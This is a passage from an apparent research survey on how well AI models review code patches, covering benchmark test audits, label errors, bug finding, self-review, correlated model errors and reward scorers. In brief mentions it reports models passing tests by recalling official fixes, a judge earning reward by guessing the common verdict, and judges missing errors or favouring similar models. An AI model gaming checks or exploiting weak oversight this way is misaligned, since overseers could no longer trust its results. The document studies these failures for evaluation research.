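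In a separate audit of free-form answers about use-after-free bugs, two security experts found that 19% to 34% of responses, depending on the model, relied on claims that couldn't be verified from the code shown. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed that one Linux function was safe because the kernel always calls it with valid data. Sonnet also cited outside knowledge, such as earlier vulnerability reports, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

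Having another model read the explanation does not reliably catch these errors. In 87% of the cases where the automatic checker found an error in the structured record, a model judge reading free-form explanations found none. This figure probably overstates how much the judge missed, because it depends on the checker being correct and compares two different kinds of explanation.

A second test provides firmer evidence because Hu and colleagues planted the errors themselves, by adding or removing steps in structured records. They then asked three models to check the altered records stage by stage. GPT-4.1 caught 10% to 44% of the errors, depending on the type of vulnerability, while DeepSeek-V3 caught 63% to 79%. Mistral Large caught at least 94%, but when checking for undeclared paths it raised false alarms on as many as 26% of the records that had a different planted error. A missing step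 is hard to notice because the surrounding text still reads smoothly.

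## Audits of the hidden tests themselves

Experiments on real patches usually use the hidden tests to decide which patches are correct. If a model approves a patch that the tests reject, the experimenter records a false acceptance, even when the tests rejected a correct patch. Since 2024, several groups have audited the tests to find out how often they are wrong.

Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies of patch correctness, explain that a passing test shows that the patch gave the expected results on the chosen inputs. Whether the patch also does what the developers wanted depends on which behaviours the tests exercise, whether the expected results are right, and whether the testing software ran the tests and read their results properly.

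Misread test logs can also produce wrong verdicts. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2025 audit called UTBoost corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and this correction alone changed the verdicts on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, two sets that overlap. Shen and colleagues made a similar mistake while preparing their Django experiment. Their script missed failures that Django reports only in a summary at the end of the log, so they replaced three patches they should have kept. They later gave those patches to their three reviewer models at every effort setting, and all 27 reviews approved them.

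### Tests that accept incorrect code

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches that had passed all their SWE-bench tests. SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, had written them using GPT-4. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the developers' fix and attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests. They judged 37 of those patches incomplete and 32 incorrect, and the other 9 changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. Aleithan's 2025 master's thesis on the same patches, also titled *SWE-Bench+*, lowered the figure to 24.7%.

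These figures come from an agent that is long obsolete, and some of the judgements behind them are doubtful. One task was to let Django's `OrderedSet` be iterated in reverse order. The developers' fix reverses the dictionary that holds the set's items, and the model's fix, which was judged incorrect, reverses that dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues write that the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python goes through its keys in reverse, so both fixes should give the same items in the same order.

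Running more tests gives firmer evidence than comparing patches by eye. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines 877 patches, produced by three systems, that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' tests, not only the ones SWE-bench selects, exposed 68 incorrect patches (8%). The researchers also generated tests to find differences in behavior between the patches and the developers' fixes, and found them in 260 patches. A difference isn't necessarily a bug. They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

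*SWE-ABS* (2026), which supplied the stronger tests in Shen and colleagues' experiment, adds tests in two stages. The first stage targets code that the patch affects but the original tests never run. In the second, a generator writes faulty patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the enlarged test suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (20%) that had passed before. But the project's researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests depended on details of the developers' fix. Stricter tests can therefore catch more faulty patches but also reject correct ones.

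Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much either. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted to LeetCode model-written programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

LiveCodeBench generates many random inputs and uses a correct program to work out the expected outputs. Random inputs tend to catch the same bugs as one another. Ma and colleagues estimate that if the tests' chances of catching a bug have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* tests are worth only about

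*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, for example, 100 tests are worth about 17 independent tests, and no number of tests is worth more than 20. If a single test has a 10% chance of exposing a certain bug, an unlimited number of them will still miss it about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A hundred fully independent tests would almost never miss it.

### Tests that reject correct code

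A test can also fail a patch that does everything the issue asks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which it had chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

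- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on implementation details that a correct patch need not share.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for features the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a related diagram tool to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. If a patch solves the problem but gives its function another name, the test file crashes on import, before it checks any behaviour. A wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The developers fixed three issues in a single change, and the benchmark uses the description of one but the tests for all three.

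Wu and colleagues point out that the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model had trouble with. It corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, so 16% of the benchmark would be flawed even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't pick had no flaws.

A model can still pass some of these tests if it remembers the official fix. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they had seemed almost impossible.

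OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither figure includes faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

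Some of these tasks had tests that were too weak. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share of broken tasks falls to about 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents'. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, so the audits roughly agree.

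Models can still pass broken tasks. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, so if 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that models passed must make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Models could have passed them because the tests were weak, or by guessing or remembering the missing detail. Other researchers have since tried to repair the benchmark. One such project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

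Whether tests are more often too loose or too strict depends on where they come from. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a model judge that screens tasks before developers use them to train coding models. In one collection, where each task relied on a single human-written test, the judge rejected 35.5% of the tasks because the test was too loose. In another collection, where tasks had several tests, it rejected 1,227 as too strict and 1,155 as too loose.

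### Patches that pass the tests and fail a fuller review

A project may have good reasons to reject a patch that passes even a fair set of tests. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2025) studied bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults. A coding agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs, and 504 made the failing test pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each of those 504 against a checklist for its bug, which a model had drafted and two developers had checked and corrected. It called 219 of them (43.5%) invalid.

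Most of its objections (60.6%) were that the patch broke a rule on the checklist, such as one about coding style or memory management, not that the code behaved wrongly. Another 26.6% of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, 7.3% were incomplete, and 5.5% caused new problems. Excluding the patches rejected for breaking a rule leaves about 86 rejected patches, or 17% of the 504.

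The judge also made mistakes. It rejected five patches because it thought they wouldn't compile, although they had already run and passed the test. To measure its accuracy, Shi and colleagues had people label 115 patches. The judge approved 22 of the 71 that people considered invalid and rejected 3 of the 44 they considered valid. It therefore called fewer patches invalid than people did, so 219 is more likely too low than too high by the human standard.

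The human ratings weren't very consistent either. In a preliminary study, three raters who each wrote their own checklist agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Even with shared checklists, raters were unanimous on only 81 of the 115 patches. They had disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly accepted.

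In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a second set of tests instead of opinion. They collected requirements that maintainers had raised in real code reviews, had a model adapt them to new bugs planted in 75 Python projects, and wrote separate tests for the bug and for the requirement. In one of the 303 tasks, a data library must raise an error when given an unsupported data type, and the review requirement is that the error message must name the type. A fix that raises the error without naming the type passes the bug test but fails the requirement test.

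Four models attempted the tasks after being shown the review requirement. Of the 644 patches that fixed the bug, 221 (34.3%) violated the requirement, with rates ranging from 29.5% for GPT-5.5 to 53.6% for GPT-4o-mini. When He and colleagues withheld the requirement, the overall rate rose to about 49%. A reviewer needs to see the requirement as well as the issue to catch these violations reliably, and could then catch them by reading the patch.

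He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural fix could repair the bug and still violate the requirement. This makes violations more common than usual, so these rates don't show how often ordinary patches break a project's rules.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people, and to say whether they would merge each one. The maintainers were not told which patches were by AI models. The projects had already merged all 47 patches by people, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them.

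METR used this 68% as the baseline, so a model scored 50% if maintainers would merge its patches for 34% of tasks. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower than they did on the tests, and maintainers wouldn't have merged about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

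The models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had a single attempt and could not respond to comments. However, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

METR also showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. Sampling could explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR hadn't chosen these patches at random. OpenAI had also deliberately audited tasks that its model found hard, where faulty tests are more likely to turn up.

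### How label errors limit measured accuracy

A reviewer that judges every patch correctly will still appear to make mistakes if the hidden tests mislabel some patches. In Shen and colleagues' set of 90 Django patches, the tests originally labelled 60 incorrect and 30 correct. When the researchers rechecked the labels, they changed 8 from incorrect to correct. In seven of these cases, the failing test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test itself was broken. The researchers also changed 3 labels from correct to incorrect, because they found inputs that the official fixes handle and the patches don't.

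Suppose the new labels are right and a reviewer agrees with all of them. Measured against the original labels, the reviewer approves 8 of 60 incorrect patches (a 13% false-acceptance rate) and rejects 3 of 30 correct ones (a 10% false-rejection rate). Its accuracy is 79 out of 90, or 88%.

A reviewer can score higher than this only by repeating some of the answer key's mistakes. A reviewer that can see the tests may do this, because it can predict that a correct patch will fail a faulty test. Ugare and Chandra's reviewer, which scored 93%, saw the tests, so errors in the answer key didn't limit its score in this way.

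Even the corrected labels may be too strict for a reviewer who has only the issue to go by. As described earlier, of the 55 patches still labelled incorrect, a model judged that 32 had failed tests that went beyond the issue. A reviewer that approved those 32 and rejected the other 23 would have a false-acceptance rate of 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower rate, 45%, at high effort.

The written reviews suggest that models sometimes notice the disputed behaviour and decide that it doesn't matter. Across all models and settings, 290 reviews approved a patch labelled incorrect, and 111 of them described the defect that made it incorrect. Shen and colleagues didn't determine whether these reviewers judged the behaviour optional or underrated a real fault. The tests can also make a reviewer look too strict. In 18 of the 27 reviews that rejected a patch labelled correct, the main complaint was about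 a real defect that the official fix shares. Models classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

A formula gives the general effect. Let *a* be the share of patches labelled incorrect that are really correct. As before, *t* is the rate at which the reviewer accepts correct patches and *f* is its true false-acceptance rate. If it treats mislabelled patches like any others, its measured false-acceptance rate is

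(1 − *a*)·*f* + *a*·*t*

The table applies this to two reviewers that both accept 95% of correct patches.

| Share of "incorrect" patches that are really correct | Measured rate when the true rate is 5% | Measured rate when the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 14% | 36.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 30% | 32% | 49.5% |

Label errors make a reviewer's improvement look smaller than it is. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a reviewer that cuts its true false-acceptance rate from 30% to 5% appears to improve only from 43% to 23%. The same formula can be used to calculate the true rate from the measured one. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the solutions they labeled incorrect were actually correct, Opus's true false-acceptance rate at high effort would be 33% instead of 45%.

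Weak tests cause the opposite problem by labeling some incorrect patches, such as Gao's `flush()` patch, as correct. If a careful reviewer rejects such a patch, the rejection is counted as false, while a careless reviewer gets credit for approving it.

Over-strict tests inflate a reviewer's apparent error rate more as coding agents improve. Suppose that in 10 of 100 tasks the tests reject every correct patch, and that in the other 90 the tests are always right. An agent that writes a correct patch 40% of the time will fail 64 tasks, but 4 of the rejected patches will be correct. A perfect reviewer will approve those 4, and so will seem to approve 6% of the incorrect patches. An agent that is right 90% of the time will fail 19 tasks, but 9 of those patches will be correct, so the same reviewer will seem to approve 47%.

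This may partly explain why Li's judges approved more of the failed patches by stronger agents. But it probably isn't the main reason for the judges' high false-acceptance rates, since Li's adjustment for wrongly failed patches lowered those rates only slightly.

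## How much stronger models narrow the gap

Faulty labels hide part of any improvement in reviewers, so some of the clearest evidence of improvement comes from a study that didn't use a benchmark's tests as its answer key. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should obey, called an *invariant*. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original bytes. Programmers often leave invariants unwritten, and a program that breaks one usually keeps running, so tools that detect crashes miss the bug.

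### Old bugs, with and without the rule

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a study of 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, which handles PNG images, and three from zstd and one from Brotli, both compression libraries. The researchers gave a model the source code from before each fix, but not the fix.

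The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. After the run, a grader checked whether any of them made the patched and unpatched versions return or print something different. Each model had three runs per bug, and the bug counted as found if at least one run produced such an input.

Given only the source code in an agentic review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic released the first of these models in September 2025 and the last in November 2026, but time doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the models also come from increasingly expensive product lines. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out only two months apart.

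The researchers then gave Mythos 5 the rule that each bug broke, along with the code. They did this for agentic review and for three other methods:

| Method, using Mythos 5 | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found from the code and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

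Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of varied inputs, and symbolic execution works out which inputs lead down each path through the code. Both can cover far more cases than a reader can, but they need a way to determine whether an output is wrong, which is the oracle problem again. The rule alone wasn't enough to make either method work, so they must have had other weaknesses too.

### Reasoning about code and knowing what it is for

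Mythos 5 found at least nine of the bugs in review only when it had the rule. The model could follow the code well enough to construct an input that triggered the fault. Without the rule, it either didn't recognise the behaviour as a fault or never looked there. A reviewer that fails this way needs better information about what the code is for, and tracing the same code more carefully may not help.

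However, the rule also served as a hint that the code might break it. A library has many rules, and a model given only one needs to check only that one. A reviewer with the project's full list would have to check every rule, and the patch might not break any. Supplying the rules in ordinary review would therefore probably help less than the jump from 11 to 20 suggests.

Stronger models can also infer some rules from the surrounding code or from knowledge of databases and the PNG format. This may partly explain why Mythos 5.2 found four more bugs than Mythos 5 without being given extra information.

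The comparison tested all nine models only without the rules, so it can't show why Sonnet 4.5 did so badly. If Sonnet had found 18 bugs when given the rules, most of the progress since then would be in working out what code is for, whereas a score of 2 would mean that most of it was in reasoning about code.

Reviewers don't always use the test results they are given, though these should in principle settle whether code is correct. Farrag describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six reviewers judged patches from a coding agent. With the official test results, five rejected fewer acceptable patches than they had without them, but only two judged every patch correctly. In another experiment Farrag cites, telling two model judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts.

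### How far the bug counts can be trusted

With only 21 bugs, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Suppose Mythos 5.2 found everything that Mythos 5 found and four more bugs. If the two models were equally good, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. The effect of the rule is much harder to attribute to chance, since nine bugs would all change in the same direction only one time in 256. But these calculations treat the bugs as independent, and 17 of the 21 came from two libraries. A model that happens to handle the PNG format well could find several at once.

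Counting the best of three runs also makes the models look more reliable than they are. A bug that a model finds in a third of its runs has a 70% chance of counting as found. The scoring could also underrate a model, because finding a different, genuine bug would earn no credit unless the fix changed that behaviour too. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the broken rule, though an input could succeed for another reason.

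Memorisation is a more serious problem for the comparison between models. Some of these bugs had been public for years, and a newer model's training data probably includes more of them. The researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code, which would reveal bugs it could describe from memory but might miss a vaguer familiarity with the corrected code. Memorisation is less of a problem for measuring the rule's effect, because remembered bugs would raise the scores achieved without the rule and make the rule look less useful than it is.

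Using only recent bugs reduces the chance that a model saw them in training. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", describes nine security bugs that Mythos had found and that the author believes are too recent for any tested model to have seen in training. Several models could identify each bug when the author pointed them at it and told them what to look for. The author chose the bugs partly because models could do this, so the result doesn't show how often models understand bugs in general. But when one of those models misses a bug in this set, it has probably failed to find the problem rather than failed to understand it.

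Finding bugs is also a different task from approving or rejecting patches, so Mythos 5.2 missing 6 of the 21 bugs does not imply a false-acceptance rate of 29%. It had to search a library for a fault, whereas a patch shows the reviewer where to start. But its task was explicitly to find bugs, and wrong guesses were not penalized. A reviewer that flagged everything as suspect could do well on this test and still reject most correct patches.

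### Older and newer reviewers on short programs

Farrag repeated an earlier experiment on short programs and found that current models wrongly rejected far fewer correct programs than older models did. Farrag also checked whether the current models rejected buggy programs for the right reason.

When the model reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time, or 85% on the two strictest test suites. According to model judges, which could compare the buggy program with the correct one, 99.5% of the reviewers' explanations identified the planted defect. In a fairly hard check of the judges themselves, they distinguished 30 genuine explanations from 30 that blamed an unchanged line in the same program.

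Two years earlier, Gu and colleagues had found that models were poor at repairing a program when told only that it was wrong. In most cases, the model was less likely to repair the program than to write a correct one from scratch. The best case was DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, where repairing worked better than starting again on 35 of 81 problems.

The improvement between the two studies is probably real, but its size is uncertain because most of the bugs in Farrag's programs were small planted changes, while Gu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of review. In Hu and colleagues' study of security bugs, correct verdicts often came with faulty reasoning.

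Current models also differ widely from one another. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the audited programs labelled correct and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Comparing one old model with one new model could therefore show a large improvement or almost none, depending on the pair.

### Errors by stronger writers

Reviewers are improving, but so are the models whose code they review. If stronger models make subtler errors, some of the reviewers' improvement will only offset the added difficulty of catching them.

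Gu and colleagues found that incorrect programs by two stronger models, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and CodeLlama 34B, were about as hard for other models to judge as incorrect programs by two weaker ones, CodeLlama 7B and StarCoder.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a large effect, though not on code. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. To compare writers fairly, they used wrong answers only to questions that every writer had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger writer. Even if Qwen2.5-72B approved every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by only 3.1 for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen3.

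Weaker writers more often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger writer might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole answer looked sound.

This explanation may also account for Gu and colleagues' different result. They removed the most obviously broken programs before having the rest judged. If weak and strong writers differ mainly in how many obvious errors they make, this filter would remove most of the difference. Their four writers were also fairly close in ability, and most of their judges did only slightly better than guessing, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

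Zhou and colleagues' figures may overstate how subtle the stronger writers' errors were. The judges answered only yes or no, so the experiment can't show whether a stricter pass mark for strong writers would have helped, as it did in Iyengar's data. Errors in the answer keys may also have inflated the figures for strong writers, as over-strict tests do for strong coding agents.

The evidence on code is less direct but mostly agrees with Zhou and colleagues. Li's judges approved failed patches more often when stronger agents wrote them, even for the same issues, and the trained scorer SWE-RM has a lower AUC on a stronger agent's work. Jiang and colleagues' judges also did worse on pairs of programs written by stronger models, though those pairs may have come from harder problems.

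### When a better reviewer helps most

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, models that were better at answering questions were generally better at judging answers too. Each judge's score was the average of the share of correct answers it approved and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On mathematics questions of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the judge's ability. But on questions that models answered correctly only 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65%.

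The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On harder questions their own answer was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. Such mistakes appeared in 39% of the false rejections on hard questions. Code reviewers may work differently, since Gu and colleagues found that a model's ability to solve a programming problem only weakly predicted its ability to check solutions to that problem.

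A better judge also made less difference when the model writing the answers was strong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each improved strong writers' results by at most 10 percentage points. Weaker writers gained more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong.

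Filtering a weak model's code with an imperfect checker can close some of the gap with a stronger model if the checker catches a larger share of the weak model's errors. Stroebl and colleagues argue that a weak model can't catch up this way, but their argument compares models whose errors get past the checker at the same rate.

These judges are all at least a generation old, so current models may not have the same limits on hard questions. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 differed far more on the logic bugs than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B did on mathematics by strong writers.

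### Models that review their own work

A model that misunderstood a requirement when writing code might misunderstand it again when reviewing that code. This would be a serious weakness, because many developers now use one model for both jobs.

Gu and colleagues tested whether models are worse at judging their own programs by having several models judge both their own and one another's. The models' relative accuracy was similar whichever model wrote the programs, and no model did especially badly on its own. Jiang and colleagues' results with newer judges agree, since the programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro that were hard for Gemini to judge were also hard for Claude Sonnet 4.

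*Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models were too trusting of test cases they had written themselves. QwQ-32B correctly approved up to 90% of the official test cases for programming problems. When models judged their own cases, some of which were wrong, most of their mistakes were to approve a wrong case. But the study doesn't compare this with how they judged wrong cases written by other models, so they may have been inclined to approve test cases regardless of who wrote them.

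Developers disagree about how much this matters. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process one Anthropic team uses. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) objects that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and that every model reviewing it is also Claude. In paddo's own records, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already approved.

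This shows that a second review can be worthwhile, but not that the second reviewer has to be a different model. Claude might have found many of the same bugs if it had reviewed the changes again from the start. The 51 changes may also have been unusually risky. A fair test would choose changes at random and have both Claude and another model give each one a second review.

### Errors that models share

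A model may be no worse than other models at reviewing its own work, partly because other models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. On a set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

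After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues report the same pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and also find that judges favour models similar to themselves.

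Some of the agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer will attract many models. If the official answer is wrong, models that give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, which would affect accurate models most.

Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

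Models seem to share errors in code too. Ma and colleagues found that the errors in programs written by models clustered tightly and were much less varied than those in programs written by people. A model reviewing code might still notice mistakes it would have made when writing it. But all six models that Hu and colleagues tested as reviewers missed some of the same vulnerable functions.

Correlated mistakes can make a team of reviewers much less effective. Suppose two reviewers each approve 30% of incorrect patches, and a patch needs approval from both. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of incorrect patches get through. If the second reviewer approves 60% of the incorrect patches that the first one approved, 18% get through, which is twice as many but still fewer than the 30% that either reviewer would approve alone.

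### What a fair comparison over time would hold fixed

To measure how much reviewers have improved, an experimenter has to give old and new reviewers the same patches. Otherwise, the choice of patches can affect the results more than any difference between reviewers does. Li's study shows this, because the false-acceptance rates for a single judge ranged widely. A separate comparison could use patches from the latest coding agents to test whether reviewers are keeping up with those agents.

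The reviewers also need the same information. Mythos 5 found nine more bugs when it was given the rule, which is more than the four-bug difference between it and Mythos 5.2. Effort matters too. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, raising Opus 5.5 from low to high effort changed its false-acceptance rate by more than the largest difference among the three Claude models at either setting.

Faulty labels can distort the trend even when everything else is the same. In Farrag's comparison, average false acceptance on the original labels fell from 11.5% for the older reviewers to 6.8% for the current ones, a drop of about two-fifths. On the audited labels, the current reviewers' rate was 1.0%. If faulty labels had added about as much to the older reviewers' rate, their true rate would have been nearer 6%, and the drop would have been more than four-fifths. This estimate is rough because Farrag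 didn't rescore the older reviewers on the audited set, which also contains a different mix of programs.

A better experiment would give several generations of reviewers the same audited patches, both correct and incorrect, for issues too recent to be in any reviewer's training data. Each reviewer would judge every patch twice, in separate sessions, once with only the issue and the code, and once with the requirements that the hidden tests check as well. If newer reviewers improved mainly when they weren't given the requirements, they would be getting better at working out unstated requirements. If they improved about equally in both conditions, they would be getting better at predicting what code does. Shen and colleagues' 90 Django patches, whose labels they have already rechecked, could be used for a first attempt, although Opus 5.5 has memorized many of the official fixes.

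## Trained scoring models used for selection and reward

Most of the reviewers described so far were general-purpose models prompted to judge code. A model trained to score code can be good at picking the best of several attempts and still fail as the reward for training a coding model.

### How a scorer learns from test results

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, follow the usual recipe on a larger scale than earlier projects:

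1. Coding agents attempt bugs from public collections. Shum and colleagues gathered over 400,000 attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable.
2. The fail-to-pass tests label each attempt YES or NO. The researchers dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since the tests for those tasks are often unfair.
3. A language model reads the whole attempt, including the agent's messages, its commands, their output and the final patch, and learns to produce the label.
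4. To score a new attempt, the developers take the probabilities that the model gives to the two words and compute

score = *P*(YES) / (*P*(YES) + *P*(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

SWE-RM scores an attempt without running any code and without access to the reference fix or the hidden tests. But the attempt includes the output of any tests the agent ran, so the score can be based on more than the patch.

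A model can also learn to earn reward by guessing the more common verdict. Deng and colleagues trained a judge of contest programs on a set in which 85% of the programs were incorrect. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its reward rose while its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In another experiment, a penalty for false acceptance raised the share of approved programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the judge approved fell from 77% to 63%.

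### Picking the best of 32 attempts

Shum and colleagues collected 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and submitted the highest-scoring attempt for each task. They tested two agents, the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, and compared SWE-RM with two older scorers.

| Scorer | Flash: tasks solved | Flash: AUC | Max: tasks solved | Max: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
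| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | – | 67.0% | – |
| SWE-Gym | 51.2% | 0.776 | 65.4% | 0.752 |
| DeepSWE | 53.2% | 0.758 | 66.2% | 0.740 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 0.783 | 74.6% | 0.768 |

With the stronger agent, both older scorers did slightly worse than a single attempt, although their AUC was nearly as high as SWE-RM's. The AUC covers all 16,000 attempts together, so a scorer can raise it by telling easy issues from hard ones. That doesn't help it choose among 32 attempts at the same issue.

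SWE-RM can also process longer attempts than the SWE-Gym scorer, which takes about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). When Shum and colleagues limited their own scorer to that length, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and selection reached 67.4% instead of 74.4%.

Because only the highest score counts, one bad score can decide a selection. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts are incorrect and each has a 1% chance of outscoring every correct one. If these chances are independent, an incorrect attempt wins about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16). With two incorrect attempts out of four, the figure is 2%. More attempts raise the chance of having a correct patch, but also the chance that an incorrect one gets an unusually high score. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes chose worse as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving.

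### Equal gains in selection, opposite results in training

Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers, A and B. When used for selection, A raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 percentage points and B raised it by 4.5. They then used each scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model trained with A improved smoothly, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

In this kind of training, the coding model makes several attempts at the same issue. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Selection depends only on the top score, but training uses all of them. Here is an invented example with five attempts:

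| Attempt | Correct? | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both scorers select attempt 1, which is correct. Six pairs combine a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The first scorer ranks the correct attempt higher in all six, for an AUC of 1, and the second does so in four, for an AUC of 0.67. The second scorer's average score is 0.5, so training with it would discourage the correct attempt 2 and encourage the incorrect attempts 3 and 4. The AUCs of the real scorers, A and B, differed by 0.095.

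A was also about three times better calibrated. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bins and compared the average score in each bin with the share of its attempts that were correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin:

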